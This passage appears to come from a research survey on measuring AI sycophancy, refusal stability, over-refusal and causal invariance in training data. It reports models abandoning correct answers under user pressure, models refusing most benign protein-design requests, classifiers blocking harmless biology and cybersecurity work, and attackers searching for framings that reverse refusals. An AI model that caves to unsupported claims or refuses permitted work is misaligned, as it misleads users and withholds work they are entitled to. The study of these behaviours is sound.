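*SWAY* tests a remedy for sycophancy, a set of worked examples in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. On debate questions, these examples brought most sycophancy scores close to zero, whereas an instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama 4 Scout worse. A model that ignored all user input would also score well, as the paper acknowledges, so the researchers gave Claude Sonnet written evidence for or against the claim on 100 of the questions. With the remedy in place, its answers still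 followed the evidence. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only one model, which also wrote the evidence.

### How firmly the model held its answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, identify a confound in every flip rate. An answer changes only if the suggestion's influence outweighs the model's initial preference for its own answer, so the flip rate mixes the two. They separate them by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters. Let a be the model's own answer and x the suggested one, with p₀ for probabilities under the clean prompt and p for probabilities under the wrapped one:

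gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

push = gap₀ − [log p(a) − log p(x)].

The gap is the initial lead of the model's original answer over the suggested option, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The suggested option can become the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Suppose one model favors its own answer over the user's suggestion by 3 to 1, and another by 100 to 1. If the suggestion divides the odds by 5 in both models, the first ends at 3 to 5 and switches to the user's answer, while the second ends at 20 to 1 and keeps its own. Both models still gave the suggestion the same weight, which by the earlier reliability calculation is the correct weight for a user who is right five times in six.

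Yao and colleagues found this pattern in 13 versions of small open models, taken from successive stages of training. The earliest versions, called base models, have only learned to continue text, while the latest are finished assistants. Later training multiplied the typical gap by roughly 2 to 20, but accuracy on most datasets changed by only a few points. As a result, the assistants changed their answers less often than the base models when the question came with "I think the answer is X", even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard. A larger gap also makes wrong answers harder to correct. To remove the confound, the researchers sort questions into fifths by their initial gap and compare suggestions, or models, only at similar gaps.

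They also found that merely mentioning an option produces much of the push. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced between a third and three quarters as much push as "I insist the answer is B". Comparing a prompt that includes an opinion with one that has no added sentence therefore counts some of the effect of mentioning the option as deference. A better control prompt mentions the same option neutrally.

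In conversation, firmness did much less to keep models from changing their answers. When the user replied to the model's first answer with "I think the answer is X", most of the assistants abandoned between 61 and 100 percent of their correct answers overall, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came with the question. Several gave up their firmest answers almost as often as their least firm ones. Yao and colleagues call this behavior compliance, because a model that weighed the user's claim as evidence would have changed its answer less often when it started out more confident.

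All of these answers were single letters, and giving a model room to reason can change the result. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, caving and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When it has enough room, the two become distinct, and self-correction is the larger effect. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then abandons 10 percent of its right answers when challenged and corrects 40 percent of its wrong ones. It loses eight right answers and gains eight, so its score stays the same, but a test of caving alone would count only the losses. *Room to Reconsider* recommends reporting both rates.

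### Bayesian measures

A correction rate still scores a change by whether the new answer is right. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead ask how far the model's stated probabilities should have moved. They accept that an opinion can be evidence, and try to isolate the extra weight the model gives it because it comes from the user.

One way to measure sycophancy is to ask the model for the probability of an outcome when the prompt contains no opinion, when it says a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and when it says the user believes this. The responses are compared by the change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For example, if the model gives 60 percent with no opinion, 70 percent for the third person and 80 percent for the user, the log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The third person's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.44, and attributing the opinion to the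 user instead raises them by another 0.54.

All six models in the main results shifted further toward the user's opinion than toward the third person's. The extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, which multiplies the odds by about 1.07 and 3.2 respectively. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.32 for the third person's opinion and by only 0.08 more for the user's. Simply comparing prompts with and without the user's opinion would have counted its whole shift of 0.40 as sycophancy, although about four fifths of that shift also occurs when the opinion is the third person's.

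However, the difference between user and stranger can shrink because the model defers more to strangers. When Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent probability estimates, its extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12. Most of this apparent improvement came from its shift for the third person, which rose from −0.04 to 0.66.

Their second measure compares the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule. The model outputs its prior probability for an outcome X, and the probability of some evidence E if X is true and if X is false. These three numbers imply a rational probability for X after seeing E. The Bayesian error is the typical distance between this probability and the one the model outputs. The harm from sycophancy is the increase in this error when the user's opinion is added.

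For example, if a model's prior for X is 0.5 and it treats the evidence as twice as likely if X is true, its final probability should be 0.67. If it gives 0.75 without the user's opinion and 0.85 when told that the user believes X, its error grows from 0.08 to 0.18. If it gives 0.55 without the opinion and 0.65 with it, its error shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02. In the data, GPT-4o mini's error rose by 0.097 in cases where it had overreacted to the evidence and fell by 0.104 where it had underreacted. Over all cases its error fell by 0.012, so an overall change near zero can hide large effects of sycophancy.

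A serious limitation of this measure is that the rational figure accounts for E but not for the opinion. A model that gave a knowledgeable user's opinion its proper weight would move away from that figure and score worse.

### Rewarding both properties

Mohsin and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the evidence in a passage and treating the user's claim to authority as pressure that carries no evidence. They test their two conditions by setting a maximum for how far pressure may move an answer and a minimum for how far the answer must move when the passage supports the opposite conclusion.

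They also turned the conditions into a training signal. Each question comes with two opposing passages, and the user always asserts the same opinion, at one of three levels of authority, so half the time the passage contradicts the user. A separate language model judges whether one text entails or contradicts another, and its judgments feed a reward with five parts:

- Pressure resistance penalizes contradicting the answer that the model gave to the same passage without pressure.
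- Context fidelity rewards a response that entails that unpressured answer.
- Position consistency rewards taking the passage's side when it contradicts the user, so that a vague response earns little.
- The agreement penalty subtracts reward for hedging and for endorsing the user's opinion.
- Factual correctness adds weight to the right answer in mathematics and physics.

The reference answer changes with the passage, so a model that gave the same answer to both passages would lose reward. Removing one term at a time suggests that resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence can be trained separately. Without the pressure term, Llama 3.1's drift under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15, while the separation between its answers to opposing passages stayed at about 0.4. Without the position term, the separation fell from 0.42 to 0.24 and the drift hardly changed.

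Across seven models, the share of pressured responses that kept the unpressured stance rose from 96.1 to 97.2 percent on factual questions and from 94.2 to 96.6 percent on questions of opinion. These gains are small, partly because the models started high. A harder test used Sharma and colleagues' test set, SycophancyEval, which applies forms of pressure that did not appear in training. The rate of sycophancy toward a suggested wrong answer fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, but remained between 53 and 64 percent. SycophancyEval applies only pressure, so it can't show whether the models also became harder to persuade with evidence.

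### Updating after suppression

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured that side effect directly. They compare four conditions:

- Baseline: the question alone.
- Pressure: after the model answers, the user says "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and then "Are you sure?"
- Evidence: the second message is "Here is a reference note", followed by a passage that supports the correct answer.
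- User evidence: the second message contains the same passage, introduced by "I think".

The yielding rate is the share of initially right answers that turn wrong under pressure. The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that turn right after the passage. Averaged over four datasets, yielding was 74 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, 71 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 50 percent for Gemma 3 4B and 17 percent for Qwen3 8B. Updating ranged from 54 to 64 percent when the passage was presented as a reference note. Presenting it as the user's own claim lowered updating in every model, to between 40 and 56 percent.

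The researchers then tried to improve these rates by training on paired prompts with two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better of two example responses more probable relative to the worse one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the better response. They applied each method to examples of holding firm under pressure, examples of updating on evidence, and both together. Llama 3.1 8B's average results over the four datasets were as follows, with changes in percentage points.

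| Llama 3.1 8B | Yielding to pressure | Updating on reference note | Updating on user's passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| DPO, pressure examples | −32 | −16 | −23 |
| DPO, evidence examples | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| DPO, both | −21 | +8 | +10 |
| Fine-tuning, pressure examples | −17 | −2 | −4 |
| Fine-tuning, evidence examples | +8 | +3 | +4 |
| Fine-tuning, both | −14 | +4 | +1 |

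Results on individual datasets can be worse than the average. On a fact-checking dataset, DPO on pressure examples cut this model's yielding to pressure by 33 points, but it also cut its updating on evidence by about 50 points. Across all four models, the same training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those 12 it made updating worse. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more afterward. Training on both pressure and evidence examples still left a trade-off in seven of the 16 combinations.

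Ma and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. They tested it on one dataset, where 5 of 36 settings improved both updating rates without increasing yielding. When they removed the overlap between the vectors for yielding and updating, 10 settings did.

These experiments have no condition in which the model simply gets a second chance to answer. The self-correction in *Room to Reconsider* suggests that some of the corrections attributed to the passage might have happened anyway.

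### Whether the trade-off is built in

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer an explanation for the trade-off. They argue that models revise their answers in response to many kinds of information in the prompt, including users' unsupported claims, which get too much weight. On this view, factual sycophancy is not mainly an attempt to win approval.

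They tested four commercial models by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. Sources that seemed credible changed more answers than the user did, and the models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source. The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the response. If the models were seeking the user's approval, this should have reduced their deference, but it made little difference.

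Claude Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 when measured only by how often each adopted the user's suggestion, which was on 21 percent of questions for Opus 5 and 78 percent for Sonnet 5. When a source described as trustworthy made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it on 27 percent of questions and Sonnet 5 on 98 percent. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many good corrections. Sonnet 5's 98 percent isn't ideal either, since it includes wrong suggestions.

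Differences in firmness between models could produce this pattern, so Shapira and colleagues varied only the mitigation within each model. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less likely to adopt suggestions from trustworthy sources, and the reductions in sycophancy and in adoption had a correlation of 0.87. In two open models, they also zeroed 1,000 weights chosen using only examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy fell and the models kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

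This is good evidence that the two behaviors share mechanisms in current models, but training may still be able to separate them. Llama 3.1 improved on both when Ma and colleagues trained it on both kinds of example, and Shapira and colleagues themselves call for methods that decouple the two.

### A source that is right half the time

A model that resists bare pressure and updates on good evidence may still have learned only to accept anything that looks like evidence. The passages in Ma and colleagues' experiments always support the truth, so a model that believed every passage would get a perfect updating rate. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) therefore adds a third test, in which the model is contradicted by a source that says it is right only half the time. The source's testimony contains no information, so the model should keep its answer.

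They trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples of resisting and updating, and varied the weight on updating.

| Weight on updating | Resists bare pressure | Updates on reliable source | Rejects source at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

As updating rises, rejection falls by almost as much. The labels in this training never depend on how reliable the source is, so it doesn't teach the model to tell the two sources apart. The training also removes the partial ability the untrained model had.

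Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples in which the source states its reliability, r, and the model should switch only if r is greater than its own confidence, p. If r is 0.75, the model should switch when p is 0.7 but not when p is 0.8, so it can't succeed by memorizing which values of r to trust. The share of correct decisions rose from 0.64 to 0.84, and the three scores in the table rose to about 0.74, 1.0 and 1.0.

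The trained model still has a large weakness in that it trusts what a source claims about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claim, the model followed the audit only 25 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent before training. A manipulative user could exploit this by claiming to be right 95 percent of the time. A thorough version of the third test should therefore include sources that make false claims about their reliability, along with the information needed to detect them.

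### A test that a stubborn model fails

A model that never changes its answer gets an ideal result on every measure based on pressure alone, including the flip rate and SWAY. Comparing a few crude policies shows which further tests are needed.

| Policy | Bare pressure | Good evidence | Source at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the answer | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Always adopt the claim | Fail | Pass | Fail |
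| Adopt anything presented as evidence | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the evidence test identifies the stubborn model, so a benchmark should report each score separately or require a minimum on each, rather than average them. The stubborn model would score 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. The untrained Qwen2.5 in Yang and Yeung's experiments averages only 0.45, even though it sometimes changes its answer when corrected.

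The evidence test also needs questions that the model initially gets wrong. The evidence must be strong enough to outweigh the model's confidence, because otherwise keeping the answer is correct. The tester should grade the response by what the evidence supports, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer.

The two controls described earlier, a neutral request to repeat the answer and a neutral mention of the alternative, make the scores easier to interpret. The tester can subtract the changes the controls produce from the changes under pressure and under evidence. The tester can then compare models on questions where they started out about equally confident.

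## Measuring refusal stability: wording, identity and chance

Tests of refusal need controls too. The most basic is to send the same prompt more than once, because a model may refuse it once and comply the next time. The rate at which decisions change between identical runs is the noise floor, and any effect of paraphrase, added framing or the user's identity has to exceed it.

### Repeating the same prompt

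A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model samples its words, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 1, between 13 and 24 percent of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label over the five runs, and 5 to 12 percent still did at temperature zero.

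Some of the variation at temperature zero probably comes from rounding differences in the hardware, which can change the model's choice between two words that are almost equally likely. Some comes from inconsistent labeling. Qwen 2.5 had mixed labels on 81 prompts at temperature zero, and for nine of these all five responses were identical. Having a separate category for partial help adds more variation. Over all temperatures, 25 percent of prompts had mixed labels on average, but only 11 percent did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

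These figures overstate the noise floor for a paired test, which compares two runs, not five. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while five runs contain at least one disagreement with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. At p = 0.9, these probabilities are 18 and 41 percent.

The noise floor also depends on the topic. In Larsen's data, refusals were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly varied for requests about self-harm. A tester should therefore measure the noise floor on the same prompts used to measure the effect.

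### Paraphrase

Wording can matter far more than chance, even for harmless requests. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) examined requests to recommend local businesses and professionals, each in several wordings. A wording that asked for a list never led to a refusal, but wordings about advice or trust led to refusals 64 to 84 percent of the time when the subject was doctors or nursing homes. Most of this gap looks like instability, because both users are looking for a doctor and are likely to use the answer in the same way. Asking whom to trust arguably calls for an endorsement, which a list does not, and this may explain some of the gap.

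Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a larger test of about 10,000 prompts, made up of 2,000 harmless seed prompts and up to five rewrites of each. They ran nine models at temperature zero. They compared each prompt a model refused with the five most similar prompts it accepted, and scored how differently the model represented and predicted their words. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7 percent of the prompts, but the confusion rate was 41 percent for Mistral and 0.4 percent for Qwen.

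That contrast probably overstates the difference between the models. Their average scores were 0.74 and 0.67, so a cutoff of 0.75 turns a moderate difference into a hundredfold one. The score also doesn't account for whether the accepted prompts are rewrites of the same seed. A more direct statistic would be the share of seeds for which the model refused some versions and accepted others.

### Added framing

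Framing adds text around a request without changing the request itself. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on questions about protein design. They also tested five of the models on 36 of the questions with four alternative system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across these versions, while those of the other three models varied by 27 to 87 points. But the Claude models had less room to vary because they refused 75 and 91 percent of the full set of questions.

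An attacker looks for a framing that works, so the relevant measure for security is whether any framing in a set reverses a refusal, not the average effect. Chance alone can also produce a reversal. A model that refuses a request 95 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of granting it at least once in ten identical runs, so the fair comparison for ten framings is ten repeats of the request without any framing.

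### The identity of the user

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 requests for career advice and made eight versions of each, every version opening with a different self-description. The descriptions varied the user's age, gender and whether they were US-born or an immigrant. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3.1 70B refused any of the 240 prompts. This is weak evidence of refusal stability, because few models would refuse anyone career advice. An identity effect is more likely to show up in requests that a model sometimes refuses.

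The tone of the answers varied more. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger US-born men than with older US-born women, an average of 0.73 compared with 0.40. The paper defines this measure as a rate per 100 words, but every published average is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests the averages are counts per response. If so, the gap is only 10 words, with 22 hedging words in 30 responses to the men and 12 in 30 responses to the women.

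The difference has a p-value of 0.012, without correction for multiple tests. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models, and about 11 of these 224 comparisons would fall below 0.05 by chance. They also collected only one response per prompt, so they have no estimate of how much responses to the same prompt vary by chance. They describe the results as exploratory, which seems right.

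Equal refusal rates at least made the comparison of tone clean. By contrast, in an experiment on favoritism between groups, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that giving the model either of two personas sharply reduced its refusals. Refusals therefore removed different answers with and without a persona, so differences between the remaining answers could reflect which ones were missing.

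Claiming a professional identity can have the opposite effect from the one the user intends. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on requests from criminal-law work and found that a prefix invoking a lawyer or a supreme court made refusals more common. In the category with the most refusals, Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one wording of the lawyer prefix and 12 with another. Apertus, another open model, refused 34 with the original wording and 57 with a paraphrase. Testing a single wording of an identity claim can therefore misstate the size of its effect.

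Many studies of identity and refusal vary something other than the user. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how a certain kind of person would classify a text. The models refused an average of 14.7 percent of prompts about offensiveness but only 1.4 percent of prompts about logical inference. On the two more sensitive tasks, they refused an average of 14.7 percent of prompts that mentioned a Black person and 4.2 percent of prompts that mentioned an able-bodied person. The choice of model affected refusal most, followed by task, persona and wording. Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the offensiveness prompts, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 percent.

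That ranking pools all the models, and wording had a large effect on some of them. Gemma 2 9B refused 13 percent of the offensiveness prompts overall, but 40 percent of the one-third that allowed a free-form answer, so it must have refused almost none of the prompts that required only a label.

Totals can also hide what happens to individual prompts. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models complete a survey on abortion stigma as 627 different personas, three times each. Llama 3.1 8B refused 52, 64 and 55 times, and no other model refused. These similar totals don't show whether the model refused the same personas each time.

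Other studies vary the group that a request is about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the most refusals for requests about Jews and Muslims and the fewest for those about Taoists. In *VISTA* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65 percent of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49 percent of those about pictures of Middle Eastern people. Such gaps may be unfair, but they don't show that the model treats users differently.

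### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs each of 200 different requests twice as a clean prompt and once as a wrapped prompt. The decision differs between the first clean run and the wrapped run for 36 requests, or 18 percent. It differs between the two clean runs for 14 requests, or 7 percent. The excess is 22 requests, or 11 percentage points.

McNemar's test suits this comparison because the two rates come from the same requests, which rules out a test for independent samples. It compares two yes-or-no results on the same items, using only the items on which the results differ. Here the results are whether the decision changed under framing and whether it changed on repetition. Suppose seven requests changed in both comparisons, which leaves 29 that changed only under framing and 7 that changed only on repetition. If the framing had no effect, the wrapped run would be just another repeat,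 and each of these 36 requests would be equally likely to land in either group. A split at least as uneven as 29 to 7 would then occur about three times in 10,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the excess of the framing rate over the repetition rate is roughly 5 to 17 points.

McNemar's test is more often used to compare the decisions themselves, which instead tests whether the framing changed the refusal rate. If 30 of the 36 changes under framing went from refusal to help and 6 went the other way, the framing made the model more permissive. If 18 went each way, the refusal rate would be the same with and without the framing, and this version of the test would detect no difference, even though the framing changed many decisions.

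Weidener and colleagues used the test this way to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with its successor, Opus 4.7. In 112 of 703 matched runs only the newer model refused, and in one run only the older model did. Five runs of one prompt are not independent evidence, so these counts overstate how certain the result is. Taking the majority decision for each prompt leaves 23 prompts that only the newer model refused and none that only the older model refused, which is still very strong evidence. To be independent, the 200 pairs in the example must come from 200 different requests, not from 40 requests with five runs each.

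The 11-point excess is not the share of requests that the framing affected. If the model refuses a request with probability p when it is clean and q when it is wrapped, the expected excess is (q − p)(1 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this is zero, whatever the value of q. Running the wrapped prompt twice as well solves this problem. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the framing rate then gives an expected value of (p − q)², which is zero only if the framing does not change the probability of refusal.

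If two runs of the same wrapped prompt also give different decisions 7 percent of the time, the average of (p − q)² is 0.11. The framing might completely reverse the decision on 11 percent of requests, or it might shift the probability of refusal by 50 percentage points on 44 percent of them. The data can't distinguish these cases, but more runs per request could. The data also don't show that the changes were mistakes, since the framing may have contained information about the likely use.

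### A model that refuses everything

Because a model that refuses every request passes all of these tests, a useful test must also include pairs of prompts that should get different decisions. RefusalBench has 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task, but one has a benign target protein, one a borderline target and one a "dual-use" target, meaning that it has both legitimate and dangerous applications. Weidener and colleagues subtract the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on dual-use prompts, a difference called Youden's J. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. They also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts that every model should refuse.

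| Model | Refuses benign | Refuses dual-use | Youden's J | Refuses clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

These figures are from May 2026, and several of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. Youden's J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research, so Grok's 81.7 percent may be better or worse than Claude's 100 percent. The benign column is easier to interpret. Kimi and Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless work in this field.

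Other tests measure over-refusal using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, the first dedicated test of this kind, has 250 safe prompts with alarming features and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses prompts that mention morphine in academic chemistry or shooting in a competitive game. It also pairs prompts on the same topic, where one asks for a factual explanation of an event and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Training on such pairs sharply reduced false refusals on new pairs.

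Refusal can also depend strongly on whether a request asks for usable content or an explanation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests to explain the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four runs. Because the sample included only requests that had been refused, some would have been answered on a second try even without rewriting. The paper estimates that this accounts for about 29 of the 265, so it explains little of the result.

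All such figures depend on recognizing refusals correctly. Anonto and colleagues and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently. The classifier in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) recorded Claude models as engaging with the request when they had withheld harmful help and directed the user to support services. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling refusal and harm separately.

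Recent over-refusal figures also depend on which part of a system refuses. Claude Fable 5.1 itself rarely refuses benign requests, but Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block some harmless work in biology and cybersecurity. For the earlier Fable 5, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refuses more benign ones too.

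### When context should change the decision

A request's stated purpose can be a permitted influence on refusal. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested models on requests to implement experiments and, in one case, changed only the sentence describing the motivation. How often Claude and Kimi refused depended on how valuable the research seemed for safety. This is reasonable if the stated motivation is true, but anyone can claim it falsely.

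Claims that make a refusal more likely are more credible. Hardly anyone with a harmless purpose says they intend to hurt someone. Suppose 1 percent of people making a request mean harm, and 5 percent of them say so, compared with 0.01 percent of everyone else. A statement of harmful intent then raises the probability that the person means harm from 1 percent to about 83 percent. People who mean harm can learn not to say so, but the statement remains strong evidence when it appears.

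Verification makes a professional role harder to fake. Anthropic relaxes its life-science safeguards for vetted people and organizations, and gives them access to Mythos 5.1 instead of Fable 5.1. Two users can then send identical text and properly get different decisions, because the relevant evidence is in the account, not the prompt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still accepts some unverifiable claims of authorization, and does so somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

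A tester can separate the effect of claiming a role from the effect of verifying it by sending each request four times, with and without the claim, from both verified and unverified accounts. Verification should change the decision on requests where the role matters. How much the claim alone should change the decision depends on how often the people who make it are telling the truth, which a tester can't learn from the model's responses.

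## Statistical signatures of invariance in preference data

Every test described so far needs both halves of a counterfactual pair, which a tester can get by writing two prompts. Preference data, the record of human choices that developers use to train reward models, usually contains only one half. It may show that a user who believed India grew the most rice preferred one response to another, but not which response that user would have preferred with a different belief. Even so, an invariant model must satisfy some statistical conditions in such data. Veitch and colleagues derived these conditions, which they call signatures, and developed a way to train models to satisfy them.

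### Splitting the input by cause

Their method concerns a model f that predicts a label Y from a text X, and a factor Z that may influence the text but should not influence the prediction. They divide the text into three parts, without having to know which words belong to which part:

- The Z-free part is whatever Z does not influence.
- The Y-free part has no causal connection to the label, though Z may influence it.
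- The shared part has causal connections to both Z and Y.

A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the Z-free part of the text. Nobody can observe that part directly, so the method relies on the statistical consequences of invariance. These depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. If Z is the review's sentiment, the shared part might include the amount of detail, because enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, which readers find more helpful. When a model guesses a film's star rating from a review, the label causes the text, because the reviewer wrote the text to explain the rating. Here Z might be the film's genre, and the model is not invariant if replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes its guess.

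Y and Z can also be correlated even when neither causes the other. They may have a common cause, as when books attract both more positive reviews and more generous voters than clothes do. Selection can also correlate them. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror films in the dataset will have unusually high ratings.

Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if, given Z and the Z-free part of the text, the rest of the text provides no more information about Y. Whether preference data meets this condition matters a great deal for sycophancy.

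### The independence that each graph implies

Their main theorem lists what every invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data.

| How the data arose | Signature | Matching fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Output independent of Z, given Y | Equalized odds |
| The text causes the label, with no selection | Output independent of Z | Demographic parity |
| The text causes the label, with selection but no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | Output independent of Z, given Y | Equalized odds |

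These results follow from tracing the arrows. In the first row, Y influences the Z-free part and is correlated with Z, so the Z-free part is correlated with Z through Y. This correlation disappears among texts with the same Y. In the second row, the Z-free part causes Y, and Z may be connected to Y too, but this alone does not make the Z-free part correlated with Z. In the third row, selection links Z to Y and so to the causes of Y, and comparing only examples with the same Y removes this link.

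For example, suppose half of all film reviews are positive, and comedies make up 30 percent of the positive reviews and 70 percent of the negative ones. Suppose also that a classifier ignores genre and labels 90 percent of positive reviews and 10 percent of negative ones as positive, whether or not the film is a comedy. It satisfies the first row, but it labels only 34 percent of comedy reviews as positive, compared with 66 percent of the others. A developer who required these two rates to be equal would push the classifier to judge comedy reviews more leniently than others, making its predictions depend on genre.

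To enforce a signature, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, based on a measure of distance between two distributions called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = max over g of | E_P[g] − E_Q[g] |,

where g ranges over a set of smooth functions. If any such function has a different average under P and Q, the distance is positive, and with a rich enough set it is zero only when the distributions are equal. The marginal penalty is the distance between the model's outputs when Z = 0 and when Z = 1. The conditional penalty computes this distance separately for each value of Y and adds the results. Training then minimizes the ordinary prediction error plus λ times the penalty. The method needs a record of Z, or a proxy such as a star rating for sentiment, but it doesn't need counterfactual pairs or, like invariant risk minimization, several sources of data.

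### Passing the signature without being invariant

A model can satisfy a signature and still depend on Z. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) analyzes the simplest case, with a yes-or-no factor and a yes-or-no output. Suppose a model approves half of the applicants in each of two groups. The approval rates would be the same whether group membership made no difference to anyone or reversed every decision, so that each approved applicant would have been rejected in the other group and vice versa.

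Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences limits how many outputs would change with Z, but the actual output rates can. If the model approves 90 percent of each group, at most 20 percent of its decisions can depend on group membership, because each such decision would be a rejection under one of the two memberships, and only 10 percent of each group are rejected.

They also prove a more discouraging result for discrete variables. In almost all causal models, an invariant function can use only inputs that Z does not influence, so if Z influences every input, the only invariant functions are constants. This is a problem if Z is a user's opinion in the broad sense. The café owner who was excited about a second location might have written every sentence differently if worried, and then a model invariant to the owner's outlook would have to give every owner the same answer. The problem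 is smaller if Z is a single stated opinion and the question is fixed.

After training a model on a signature, a developer can check the model with a few counterfactual pairs. Veitch and colleagues tested their method this way in 2021, using BERT, an early language model.

In one experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in Amazon reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", and selected reviews so that the suffix correlated with the rating. The rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. When they swapped the suffixes, the predicted rating flipped in 1.4 percent of reviews with the conditional penalty and in at least 2.8 percent with the marginal one. Strong marginal penalties also made the model much less accurate.

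They also tested real differences in sentiment by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The matching penalty made models less sensitive to the swaps when predicting either helpfulness votes or whether the product was clothing. On the clothing task, where the label causes the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty. A developer who gets the causal graph wrong can therefore make the problem worse.

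### When an invariant model is also the most accurate

An invariant model gives up information, so it often does slightly worse on data like its training data. Its advantage should appear when the correlation between Y and Z changes. Veitch and colleagues consider populations with the same causal graph and the same share of each label, but different non-causal correlations between Y and Z. They prove that the best invariant model for one of these populations is also the best invariant model for the others if any of these conditions holds:

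- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from selection alone.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious and comes from a common cause alone, and the effects of the common cause and the Z-free part on Y simply add up.

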